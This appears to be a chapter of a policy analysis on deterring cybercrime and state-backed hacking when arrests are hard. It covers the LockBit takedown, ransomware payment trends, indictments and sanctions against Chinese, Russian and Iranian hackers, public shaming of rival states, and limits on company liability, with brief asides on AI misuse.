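*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes how countries are already negotiating over new offences, including some involving AI, although the treaty has not yet taken effect. China wants to outlaw intentionally spreading false information with AI, and to make advertising, technical and payment companies potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. Russia's list includes the criminal use of AI, extremism and offences involving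 historical content. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap first.

Anjum and Abdalla seem right that the existing text is neutral about technology, so it can already cover a fraud or intrusion committed with AI. The obstacle in such a case is usually the suspect's government, and adding a crime to the text doesn't make that government more willing to cooperate.

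### The operation against LockBit

Ransomware gangs are a good test of what police can do without arrests, because many of their leaders live in Russia, where foreign police can't arrest them. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the gang can demand payment to restore them. Most gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it on a "leak site".

LockBit was the largest such gang. Its core group built the software and ran the leak site, and outside hackers called affiliates used both to attack victims. LockBit accounted for 25 percent of ransomware attacks in the year before the police acted, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) puts its total at more than 2,500 victims and over $500 million in ransoms.

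In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI, Europol and police from about ten other countries seized LockBit's servers, leak site and source code. They also obtained more than 2,500 keys for unlocking victims' files. They then used the leak site, where LockBit had threatened its victims, to expose the gang and its nearly 200 affiliates.

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, from May 2024, reports from captured records that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid, and that its unlocking tools sometimes failed. The affiliate responsible for an attack on a children's hospital stayed with the group, built another 127 attacks and collected several ransoms, although LockBit had apologised for the attack and announced the affiliate's expulsion. Of the 194 affiliates, up to 114 seem never to have received a ransom, though they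 had paid thousands to join.

These disclosures damaged the trust that affiliates and victims had placed in LockBit. Affiliates had relied on it to hide their identities, and now knew that the police had its records. Victims had paid partly because LockBit promised to delete their data, and the disclosures were evidence that it could not be trusted to do so. Victims' loss of trust is a form of deterrence by denial, because it makes the crime less profitable.

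On 7 May 2024, the police named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The United States unsealed 26 charges against him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, according to SecurityWeek's *LockBit Ransomware Mastermind Unmasked, Charged*. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him the same day, including asset freezes and travel bans, according to the UK government.

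An asset freeze matters little to someone who keeps no money in the countries that impose it, but it also restricts the people who might pay him. A company that sends a ransom to a sanctioned person risks breaking the law, and so may an insurer or negotiator who helps. The sanction works partly by threatening victims, whom those countries can punish. A sanctioned gang can try to keep victims paying by using another name. Arete, a company that helps ransomware victims, reports that police used the captured LockBit data to identify Aleksandr Ryzhenkov as an affiliate with more than 60 attack builds. Ryzhenkov also belonged to Evil Corp, a gang that the United States had sanctioned in 2019, and working under LockBit's brand would have concealed that connection from victims.

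### What happened to LockBit

Britain's National Crime Agency reported in May 2024 that LockBit's average monthly attacks in the country had fallen by 73 percent since February, and that only 69 affiliates remained active. The remaining attackers seemed less skilled. LockBit hid part of the decline by listing old victims again and claiming other gangs' attacks.

These figures suggest a large effect on LockBit, but the agency was evaluating its own operation less than three months later and had no comparison group. The 194 affiliates had accumulated over a long period, while the 69 were active during a few weeks, so the fall is partly a result of how the agency counted. The agency published the figures on the day it named Khoroshev, so they reflect the effects of the seizure, the exposure of affiliates and the news about both, but not those of the naming or the sanctions.

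Some affiliates moved to competing gangs, according to the October 2024 update that Arete summarises. Because of this displacement, the fall in LockBit's attacks overstates the fall in ransomware. To resume work, a wanted affiliate needs another gang willing to accept someone whose name the police may already have.

LockBit came back, and its brand has outlasted the seizure of its servers and the naming of its leader by more than two years. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counts 26 new names on its leak site in one week of June 2026 and 33 the next, then four to ten a week from early August. In August LockBit claimed to have broken into US Bank, but SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026) reports that the bank had found no sign of unauthorised access at that point. LockBit has invented victims before,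 so these counts are an unreliable measure of how many attacks succeed.

### Payments and attacks overall

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, now estimates that ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 (initially estimated at $1.1 billion) to $892 million in 2024. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports payments of about $820 million for 2025, while attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50 percent.

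The apparent 8 percent fall in 2025 may not be real, because Chainalysis keeps finding payments after a year ends. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and its first estimate for 2025 was about 1 percent higher. Payments therefore seem to have dropped in 2024, the year of the LockBit operation, and then stayed roughly level.

The share of victims who pay has fallen much further. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives 78.9 percent for 2022, 72.2 percent for 2023 and 63.8 percent for 2024. The figure for 2025 was 28 percent. Gangs made up for this by charging more, and the median payment rose by 368 percent to nearly $60,000. If the rate is payments divided by claimed attacks, victims that gangs invent will lower it. But a 50 percent rise in claims with no change in payments would have lowered the 2024 rate only to about 43 percent, so fewer victims probably paid as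 well.

Attacks remained frequent in 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026) puts the worldwide total for May at 749 incidents.

There are several plausible explanations for why more attacks did not bring in more money. The police operation against LockBit may have replaced one efficient gang with many smaller and less competent ones. Another leading gang, ALPHV, shut down in March 2024 after apparently cheating an affiliate out of a $22 million ransom, which would have damaged trust among criminals even if the police had done nothing. Companies may also have better backups, and may have learned from LockBit's records or from experience that paying does not protect stolen data.

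Attacks have also become cheaper. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) reports Chainalysis's finding that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Chainalysis links the growth in attacks to these lower prices, cheap ransomware and AI tools that require less skill. Lower costs bring in new attackers and make small businesses worth attacking, so attacks could increase even while enforcement discourages some experienced criminals.

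The annual totals can't separate these explanations, but they do show that the operation didn't reduce the number of attacks for long. An effect on revenue is more plausible because payments fell in the year an effect would be expected. However, Chainalysis's figures include no unaffected gangs for comparison.

### Suspects who travel

Khoroshev may never stand trial in the United States, but other people linked to LockBit were easier to arrest because of where they lived or went. In August 2024, Israeli police arrested Rostislav Panev, a Russian-Israeli whom American prosecutors accuse of writing software for the gang, and Israel extradited him to the United States the following March. American police had arrested another Russian, Ruslan Astamirov, in Arizona in 2023, and he later pleaded guilty to taking part in LockBit attacks.

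Those chances also change over an offender's life. A 20-year-old with little money may have no plans to leave Russia, but at 35 the same person may want to take a family on holiday abroad. A safe haven also offers much less protection over a career than in any single year. If a charged hacker had a 3 percent chance each year (an invented figure) of entering a country that makes the arrest, the chance of arrest over 20 years would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent.

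Offenders may still ignore this risk because most of it lies far ahead. For someone who discounts each year by a factor of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, a punishment ten years away counts about a tenth as much as the same punishment today. If we discount each year's chance of arrest this way and add up all 20 years, the 46 percent chance is equivalent to an immediate chance of about 11 percent.

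The suspect's government can also undo an arrest. Officers in the Maldives detained the Russian hacker Roman Seleznev in 2014, and an American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison in 2017. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. In June 2025, French police arrested a Russian basketball player, Daniil Kasatkin, at a Paris airport because the United States suspected him of negotiating ransoms for a gang. His lawyer denied the accusation. Russia got him back in an exchange in January 2026, before France extradited him. If hackers expect such exchanges, they will expect to serve less time if they are arrested.

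Travel bans can make arrests less likely. Britain's ban on Khoroshev is meant to keep him out of a country where police want to arrest him. The ban makes more sense as a penalty in its own right, once investigators have given up hope that he will make the mistake of travelling there.

### When disruption can replace arrest

The police operation against LockBit worked best where the gang depended on trust. Affiliates had to believe that the gang would protect their identities, and victims had to believe that paying would help. Police could damage both beliefs from abroad because they had the gang's records. A criminal who works alone has no affiliates to lose, and a small team of old friends may be hard to frighten with a list of names. For AI misuse, this approach should therefore work better against services that sell illegal AI tools to strangers than against individual users.

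Going after the money doesn't require the offender to trust anyone. It works when payments have to pass through a cooperative company or country and investigators act before the criminals cash out. Ransomware gives investigators some time because victims negotiate, whereas fraud victims often learn of the crime after the money has gone. Banning ransom payments could reduce the gangs' income further, but it would place part of the burden on victims such as hospitals that need their files back.

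Seizing infrastructure can substitute for arrest only while the infrastructure is slow or expensive to replace. Booters replaced their web addresses within hours. LockBit had a new leak site within weeks but took much longer to recover its business, mostly because it had to rebuild its reputation. New gangs will probably recover faster as access gets cheaper and AI tools improve, because they will have less skill to assemble and less reputation to lose.

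Police can repeat these operations and may have to. An arrest removes one person for years, unless a government trades the prisoner back, but police have to repeat a seizure when the gang returns. Repetition is worthwhile when each round takes investigators less work than it causes the criminals. That was probably true of LockBit in 2024, when police obtained the records of an entire network in one operation. It is unlikely to be true of someone running an open-weight model at home in a safe haven, who has no partners or customers and no servers that police could seize.

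## The record of accusing, indicting and sanctioning states

A government that orders an intrusion will not arrest the people who carried it out. Targeted countries have mostly responded with public accusations, criminal charges and sanctions, and can rarely do more.

One such chance came in April 2018, when Dutch authorities detained four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park (Machtiger 2022, *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*). Their rented car held equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons next door, which was investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain. The men had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow. American prosecutors charged them that October. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, think the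 Dutch probably sent the men home instead of extraditing them because the American charges weren't ready in April. The Dutch government also said it had not been running a criminal inquiry.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

Few cases come with abundant physical evidence. In *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) distinguish technical, political and legal attribution, which have different requirements.

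Technical attribution traces an operation to its source through the attackers' software, servers and working habits. Intelligence agencies, security companies and a few civil society groups do this work. Their attribution can be good enough to block an attacker even when it relies on evidence that a government won't publish. If the attackers used a hosted AI model, the provider's records may help, for example by linking several accounts to one operator, but they would rarely show who gave the operator orders.

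Political attribution is a government's decision to name the culprit in public, which no court has to approve. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, accepts that politics may largely determine whether a government goes public, but argues that legal standards should govern any public accusation against a state. More governments are now willing to make such accusations. RUSI, a London defence institute, notes in a 2025 paper that France publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks for the first time in April 2025, and that Singapore, which has reason to be careful in its region, attributed operations to Chinese actors that July.

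Legal attribution requires showing that the act counts as the state's own and that it broke international law. The usual test comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission. A state is responsible for its own organs, so anything Russian military intelligence does is legally an act of Russia. It is also responsible for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. Praising patriotic hackers is not enough to adopt their conduct.

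It is harder to hold a state legally responsible for hired hackers and tolerated gangs. A state is responsible for them if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets this as "effective control", and Hakmeh and colleagues explain that paying a group or suggesting targets does not meet the test. An international tribunal used a looser standard, "overall control", for organised groups in the Yugoslav wars. A state's ties to a ransomware gang such as LockBit would probably not meet either standard.

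Even when the link to a state is clear, governments disagree about which operations are illegal. Hakmeh and colleagues report that no state has yet explicitly connected a public accusation to a breach of international law. Some states fear retaliation or lack the evidence, and others want to keep the freedom to run similar operations.

A successful legal claim would entitle the victim to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as breaking into the attacker's servers. Countermeasures must be proportionate and aimed at making the other state comply with the law. But governments can expel diplomats or end cooperation without proving a claim under the strict rules on state responsibility, because those acts are lawful anyway.

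Due diligence is a way to hold a safe haven responsible without proving that it directed the attackers. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. The victim would have to show that the government knew of the attacks and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. Most of the states that have published a position treat this as a binding duty, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not consider it part of customary international law. Governments also disagree on how much a state has to know. Hakmeh and colleagues expect the principle to do little to restrain Russia, which has long ignored it, though it may encourage other countries to improve their ability to investigate.

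### How charges differ from statements and sanctions

An indictment on its own usually names individuals and commits prosecutors to proving a crime. The table compares it with two other ways to accuse a state or its hackers.

| Response | What it requires | Whom it usually names | Direct consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic statement | A government's own judgment | A state or one of its agencies | Diplomatic pressure |
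| Sanction | A decision under sanctions law | People, companies or military units | Frozen assets, travel bans and limits on doing business |
| Bare indictment | Evidence that persuades a grand jury | Individuals | Arrest in a country that cooperates |

An American indictment is more credible than a press statement because a grand jury has to find probable cause to believe the accused is guilty, and prosecutors have to be ready to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt at trial. It is much weaker than a conviction because the grand jury hears only the prosecution's side.

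Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official, thought in 2014 that prosecutors would find it very difficult to prove charges against Chinese officers without revealing how the United States spies on China. That problem never arises if the accused stay at home, unless the accused is a company, which can hire American lawyers to fight the case even if none of its people can be arrested. The Justice Department eventually dropped charges against two indicted Russian companies. Hinck and Maurer (2020) describe this as a new challenge to the American strategy in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them*.

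Assembling evidence also takes time. In the October 2020 case against six Russian military intelligence officers, the average gap between crime and indictment was about three years, according to CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace*. Charges are therefore a poor way to deliver swift punishment, if speed matters to an intelligence service at all.

Few other countries use charges this way. Germany issued a warrant for a Russian officer over the hacking of its parliament, but Swedish prosecutors declined to pursue Russian officers because the officers had acted for their government. British prosecutors need strong evidence to bring charges, and according to RUSI, Britain has little prospect of arresting foreign intelligence officers. Ukraine went further than any of them in 2024, when one of its courts sentenced two hackers from Russia's security service in their absence for more than 5,000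 attacks.

### Ninety-three people charged

Hinck and Maurer found at least 24 American cases from 2014 onwards, against 93 foreign nationals, in which prosecutors alleged, or there was good reason to think, that a foreign state was behind hacking or online influence operations. Chinese hackers were charged in seven cases, Iranians in seven, Russians in six, Syrians in three and a North Korean in one. Only 6 percent of the people charged had been arrested.

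Those arrests fit the prediction that freelancers have more to fear than career officers. Hinck and Maurer describe five of them, and identify none of the people arrested as a serving officer. One was Karim Baratov, a criminal hacker in Canada who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo. Another was Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian whom Turkey arrested and extradited. He pleaded guilty, but President Obama conditionally pardoned him as part of the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

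Machtiger later counted 15 indictments of state-affiliated hackers, lower than the earlier count of 24 because the counting rules differ. From 2005 to 2020, a Council on Foreign Relations database listed 155 suspected state-affiliated operations against American targets, 71 of them Chinese. That is about one indictment for every ten operations, although some indictments covered several.

If a tenth of operations led to charges and 6 percent of the people charged were arrested, the chance of arrest would be about 0.6 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines different datasets and leaves out undetected operations, but it is close to the invented 0.48 percent chance of conviction in a safe haven from the earlier discussion of the chain of certainty.

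### What charges can do besides deter

Hinck and Maurer concede that charges do not seem to hurt hostile states enough to make them stop, but argue that charges serve other purposes. In a 2019 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, they called most of the indictments "speaking indictments" because their main effect is to inform the public about how an operation worked.

Indictments are aimed partly at a domestic audience. Big American banks wanted a public response after Iranian hackers flooded their websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013, and the charges of March 2016 were largely meant to satisfy the banks. Charges can also settle doubts about who was responsible, as when prosecutors published a large amount of technical evidence in 2018 about North Korea's role in the Sony attack.

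Charges can disrupt an operation by exposing its people and tools. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of the Chinese company Boyusec with stealing trade secrets. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese state, though security researchers had linked Boyusec to China's intelligence service. The company disbanded within a month. When the American, British and Dutch governments exposed the Russians whom the Dutch had caught, an investigative group used the names to find 305 apparent military intelligence operatives in a vehicle register. Neither result depended on an arrest. But disbanding a company doesn't stop its employees from working elsewhere, so these cases are better evidence of disruption than of deterrence.

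In the longer run, charges may help establish which acts governments consider unacceptable, and they give allies something specific to support. They may also make freelance hackers reluctant to work for a state, though Hinck and Maurer regard that as unresolved.

Charges also risk revealing intelligence sources, and other governments may respond by charging American hackers, although Hinck and Maurer knew of no such case by 2020. Prosecuting some operations may even imply that the rest are acceptable.

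### China from 2014 to 2018

The strongest argument that indictments deter states concerns China. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing commercial secrets from companies including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. American prosecutors had never before publicly accused a foreign state of a role in hacking.

A month later, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese aerospace businessman, at the request of the United States. He had helped military hackers find files about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter. The public hardly noticed, but according to later reporting that Hinck and Maurer cite, Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers. Beijing may therefore have been impressed by the threat of arrest rather than by indictments alone.

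In April 2015 the US Treasury gained the power to impose sanctions for hacking, and by August the press was reporting that the US government was preparing to use it against China. In September President Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement was not legally binding and did not cover ordinary espionage.

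Intrusions had already fallen by then. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and published the results in *Redline Drawn* (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, the month before the indictment, and fewer than five in May 2016. An article on Lawfare gives monthly counts of 60 to 70 in 2014 and below 10 from the autumn of 2015. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reports a 90 percent fall over two years.

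Researchers reported in late 2017 and early 2018 that Chinese hacking for trade secrets was increasing again. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of stepping up economic espionage, and the US government used the accusation to justify tariffs. That autumn Belgium extradited a Chinese intelligence officer to the United States, though his case did not involve hacking. US prosecutors also charged two more officers and five hackers over a campaign against aerospace companies.

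In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two men over a 12-year hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. The United States now formally accused China of violating the 2015 agreement, and twelve allies publicly condemned China's behaviour. But the Treasury opposed sanctions on the Chinese firms involved because the two countries were in trade talks.

### Why the intrusions fell

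According to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016), FireEye identified 262 network compromises in the United States and 25 other countries between early 2013 and June 2016. Five months at 60 a month would exceed that total, so FireEye's monthly figures must count a long-running intrusion again in each month it remained active. Part of the fall in those figures could therefore have come from companies finding and removing intruders sooner. FireEye also saw mainly intrusions into its own clients' networks.

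Even so, a fall of 90 percent is too large to dismiss, and there are several plausible explanations for it.

The timing supports the view that the indictment reduced Chinese cyberattacks. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the fall, which began in mid-2014, as proof that their approach worked. But Su Bin's arrest and much other publicity about Chinese hacking came at the same time. With only one country and one fall to study, their effects can't be separated from the indictment's.

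The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it may have helped produce the agreement and keep the numbers low. Former officials at the meeting that the RUSI paper is based on thought that the prospect of wider economic measures had some influence on the 2015 negotiations, while sanctions on Chinese individuals have had little direct effect. This fits the earlier model of a state's decision, in which economic damage to the country matters but an officer's prison sentence hardly does.

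Another explanation is Xi's domestic reforms, which had little to do with the United States. Since 2012 he had been centralising control of the armed forces and campaigning against corruption, which would have stopped officers from hacking companies for private profit. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* lists these reforms among FireEye's suggested causes, alongside public exposure and American pressure. The later recovery also fits this explanation, since some researchers attributed it to a shift of work from the army to the civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

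Finally, the hackers may have become harder to detect. In that case the number of intrusions fell less than FireEye's count did. Later discoveries partly support this. The theft of hundreds of millions of guest records from the Marriott hotel group, for example, continued after the agreement, and some of the thefts charged in the later indictments also took place after it.

These explanations can all be partly true. An embarrassing indictment might have given Xi another reason to bring army hackers under control, and the hackers who kept working would have had good reason to hide better. In that case, the indictment would have achieved restrictive deterrence at most.

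### Does accusing without punishing make things worse?

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, call the indictment policy "a magnificent failure" when judged by its public results. They attribute the apparent slowdown in Chinese hacking mainly to better concealment and Xi's reforms. They argue that travel restrictions and some embarrassment did China very little harm compared with what it gained, which was commercial secrets worth billions of dollars and a huge store of information about Americans.

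They also think that charges without a serious response can encourage other attackers, by showing that the United States can't or won't retaliate. Suppose a third country believes there is a 50 percent chance that the United States would identify its hackers, and a 50 percent chance that it would then retaliate. The chance of a penalty is 25 percent. After watching the United States identify Chinese officers by name and do little else, the third country raises the first figure to 90 percent and lowers the second to 20 percent. The chance of a penalty falls to 18 percent, even though American attribution is much better than the third country expected.

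Justice Department officials argue the opposite, that never charging state hackers would lead other hackers to conclude they could act with impunity. Both arguments are about what observers infer from an American response, but nobody seems to have measured whether third countries attack more or less after an indictment.

The two pairs of writers disagree less than their language suggests. Hinck and Maurer accept that the threat of charges clearly wasn't enough to hold China to the agreement, but they argue that the 2014 indictment helped to produce that agreement and that the G20 countries then adopted the same rule. They compare the work to policing organised crime, where nobody expects a few prosecutions to end the problem. Goldsmith and Williams had already argued that a rule against commercial theft doesn't exist if states keep breaking it without much penalty.

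They also disagree about when China broke its promise. Hinck and Maurer write that charges before December 2018 concerned either espionage without hacking or thefts that had ended by September 2015. But their own list of cases includes alleged thefts by Boyusec as late as May 2017, which supports the critics.

Later cases have not improved the policy's reputation. After the United States charged Chinese hackers over the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax, Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* called such charges, on their own, "a hopelessly anemic response". The fact that theft continued rules out complete deterrence but not a modest effect, because it doesn't show how much theft there would have been without the charges.

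### Sorting state hackers by motive

Indictments may work on some offenders and not others. Nguyen (2022), in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a political science dissertation, argues that the offender's motive makes the difference. Its model resembles Becker's. Deterrence succeeds if

P_C·C > P_B·B,

where C is the cost the attacker expects, B is the expected benefit, and P_C and P_B are the probabilities of each.

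An indictment on its own publicly labels someone a criminal. For an attacker who wants status, this lowers the benefit of the attack (B), because stolen technology brings less prestige when everyone knows who stole it. For someone who hacks for excitement, the benefit is small to begin with, so even a slight risk of arrest may outweigh it. An indictment doesn't reduce the benefit for an attacker who wants money, because the attacker keeps the money.

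| Motive | Prediction | Main example | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Usually deterred | Chinese army hackers, 2014 | Intrusions fell steeply |
| Thrill | Usually deterred | Two Iranians behind the SamSam ransomware, 2018 | Attacks stopped at once |
| Profit | Not usually deterred | North Korea's Lazarus Group | Attacks continued |

Nguyen infers motives from behaviour, and some of the classifications are open to dispute. The SamSam attackers locked the files of hospitals and city governments and demanded payment in Bitcoin, which suggests they were seeking profit. If so, the example contradicts the theory instead of supporting it. The US Treasury also sanctioned two other Iranians at the time of the indictment and published their Bitcoin addresses, so the attackers may have stopped for reasons other than fear of exposure.

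Nguyen similarly classifies the 2015 theft of American government personnel files as profit-seeking because the files would be so useful for blackmail and for identifying spies, although there was no sign that anyone sold them. The 2009 theft of technology from Google and other companies is classified as prestige-seeking, although that information was valuable too. Categories this flexible make it easy to classify a case in whichever way fits the argument. The dissertation also argues that Chinese hackers shifted from seeking prestige to seeking profit after 2014, and treats this as evidence of deterrence. A skeptic might say that the hacking continued and only its classification changed.

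Some results count against the simplest version of the theory. Nguyen finds that charges failed to deter a group of prestige-seeking Iranians, and suggests that economic sanctions had already left them with nothing more to fear. Charges also failed to stop Russian disinformation campaigns.

Case studies like these can establish the order of events, show that a mechanism is possible, and reveal that a theory fails in a case where it should hold. They can't show how often indictments work, because the dissertation has no comparison group of similar hackers who were not indicted. In a more convincing test, researchers would classify each group's motive without knowing what it did after the indictment, then compare the indicted groups with similar groups that prosecutors never charged.

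Publicity can also add to an offender's status. According to RUSI, Russian intelligence operatives have sometimes received praise at home after foreign sanctions.

### Sanctions on officers, proxies and enablers

The RUSI paper on sanctions draws on a meeting of officials, researchers and security experts in September 2025. Participants agreed that asset freezes and travel bans are unlikely to deter foreign intelligence officers.

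State hackers depend on cryptocurrency exchanges, technology suppliers and companies that rent out servers, and these enablers may be more vulnerable than the hackers themselves. An exchange needs banks and customers, so it may drop a sanctioned client to protect itself. Criminal groups are even more vulnerable, because affiliates leave a group whose reputation is damaged, as happened to LockBit.

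North Korea's hackers still steal large amounts of cryptocurrency, but sanctions and seizures have made it much harder for them to turn it into usable money. As an invented example, if launderers raised their fee from 5 to 25 percent because of the added risk, a theft of $100 million would bring in $75 million instead of $95 million. The threat of punishment deters exchanges from handling the money, and this works against North Korea as deterrence by denial, because it reduces what the country gains from each theft.

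Governments have only recently begun to use sanctions this way. Canada first did so in November 2025, when it sanctioned companies that supplied digital infrastructure for Russia's operations against Ukraine. The European Union has been more cautious. All 27 members must approve each listing, and RUSI counts only 17 people and four organisations listed under the EU's cyber sanctions since 2019. The listings often come long after the offence and with little public evidence.

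Proxies fall between officers and enablers. Many travel or live outside the country they help. In December 2025 the United States charged Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian whom another country had extradited, over attacks by two pro-Russian groups. Prosecutors say Russian military intelligence founded and funded one of them. Hakmeh and colleagues think the case plausibly raises the perceived risk for people on the edges of such groups.

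Police also warned volunteers who had lent their computers to one of the groups, NoName057(16), that they could face prosecution. Authorities believe some stopped, but nobody has verified how many. These volunteers are more like the booter customers than intelligence officers, so the warning may well have deterred some. Hakmeh and colleagues find that pro-Russian activity has continued because groups change their names, servers and payment methods after each operation. They call the results tactical successes that have not produced strategic deterrence.

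Firmer evidence than such judgments is hard to get. American officials announce sanctions together with indictments, technical warnings and diplomatic protests because they believe the combination is stronger. That may be good policy, but it leaves no way to tell which part had an effect. The value of frozen assets is a poor measure of a sanction's effect when the targets had none to freeze, and the EU has hardly any data on that value. Governments often fail to say which behaviour a sanction should change. And since states hack in secret, a fall in detected operations may only mean that they are hiding better, as in the Chinese case.

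The opinions in the RUSI paper also come partly from officials who had worked on sanctions, so they are not neutral, although the officials were frank about the weaknesses. The effect on enablers would be the easiest to check independently. Researchers could record whether exchanges and hosting companies drop sanctioned clients, how quickly those clients find replacements, and what the replacements charge.

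### Shaming a rival

In theory, naming and shaming labels an act as deviant and leads other states and the public to condemn it, until continuing does the offending state more harm than good. Political scientists have tested this mainly on human rights, where there are many more cases than in hacking.

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton examined whether criticism from the United Nations, human rights groups and the Western news media was followed by better human rights practices in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Governments often strengthened political rights after being criticised, for example by holding elections. Killings and torture rarely declined, and sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggests that some governments could not control the people responsible for the abuses, while others used violence to cancel out the effect of their visible reforms.

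Matthew Krain's *J'Accuse!* (2012), a study of genocides and mass political killings, is more encouraging. It found that public condemnation was associated with less severe killing afterwards. Such studies have to account for the fact that the worst governments attract the most criticism, since a simple comparison would make shaming look harmful even if it helped.

China's behaviour after 2015 parallels the mixed response that Hafner-Burton found. The government made a public promise about commercial theft, and army hackers seem to have done less of it, but the civilian intelligence service later took over much of the work. An accuser can miss this kind of displacement within a state by watching only the behaviour it condemned. A critic who counted only the army's intrusions, for example, would have seen an improvement.

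The effect of an accusation also depends on the relationship between the two states. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that governments readily criticise rivals because they have little to lose, but that criticism from a rival is the least likely to work. The accused leader can present it as a hostile power's attack on the nation and win support at home by defying it. Criticism from a friendly government is harder to dismiss because it puts a valued relationship at risk, but friendly governments are reluctant to offer it.

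Terman and Erik Voeten found evidence for part of this in a UN process in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but those partners accepted their criticism more often than similar criticism from other countries.

Most American accusations of hacking are against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, so Terman's argument predicts a good deal of defiance, and there has been plenty. North Korea called the charges over the Sony attack a smear campaign and said the accused man did not exist. Russia responded to investigations of its sports doping and of the poisoning in Britain by hacking the organisations involved. Hinck and Maurer observe that shaming pressured Russia to act, but that Russia responded by hacking more aggressively to discredit its accusers.

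China's agreement in 2015 may not be an exception, because China was a major trading partner facing a threat of sanctions, and its government had more at stake than its reputation. If the argument is right, an accusation from a country the offender wants to keep as a friend could also have more effect than another from Washington. Singapore's decision to speak about Chinese hacking may therefore matter more than the country's size would indicate, although there is no study of its effect.

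The human rights findings may not fully apply here. Torture is illegal everywhere, whereas most governments accept espionage and many practise it. The database that Machtiger uses attributes 17 operations to the United States, and Machtiger thinks the true number is far higher. American officials have tried to avoid accusations of hypocrisy by condemning the theft of secrets for companies while treating ordinary spying as normal. For instance, they regarded the theft of the personnel files as traditional espionage and did not bring charges. Because most governments accept ordinary espionage, accusing a rival of using AI for it would probably have little force, while an accusation of fraud or attacks on hospitals would be harder to dismiss.

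## Studies of liability, fines and publicity for companies

Companies are usually easier to punish than spies or foreign gangs. A company that wants customers needs a name, an address and a bank account, and it has a reputation to lose. Lawmakers who can't reach someone misusing an AI model may therefore threaten the company that supplies it. The threat reduces misuse only if the company responds in a way that hinders the offender.

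### Offenders who cannot pay

A court can't collect more in damages than a person owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and so will take too little care.

Suppose a company could cause $100 million of harm but has assets of only $10 million. A precaution costing $1.5 million would cut the chance of the harm from 20 percent to 10 percent. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it would prevent $10 million of expected harm (0.1 × $100 million). Under strict liability, the company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, but it can pay no more than its $10 million in assets. The precaution would therefore save it only $1 million in expected payments (0.1 × $10 million), which is less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it.

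A negligence rule gives this company a stronger incentive to take the precaution, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, taking it saves the company the whole expected payment of 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million, which is more than the precaution costs. But a company with only $5 million would ignore the precaution under either rule.

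Shavell's model is about accidents, but the same limit applies to deliberate harm. He suggests criminal penalties for people with too few assets for liability to deter them, but a state can't imprison an offender who isn't in custody.

Shavell also considers compulsory insurance, which makes a company pay for expected harm through its premiums. Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can check the company's precautions. Otherwise the company may become less careful, because it is no longer risking its own assets. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors.

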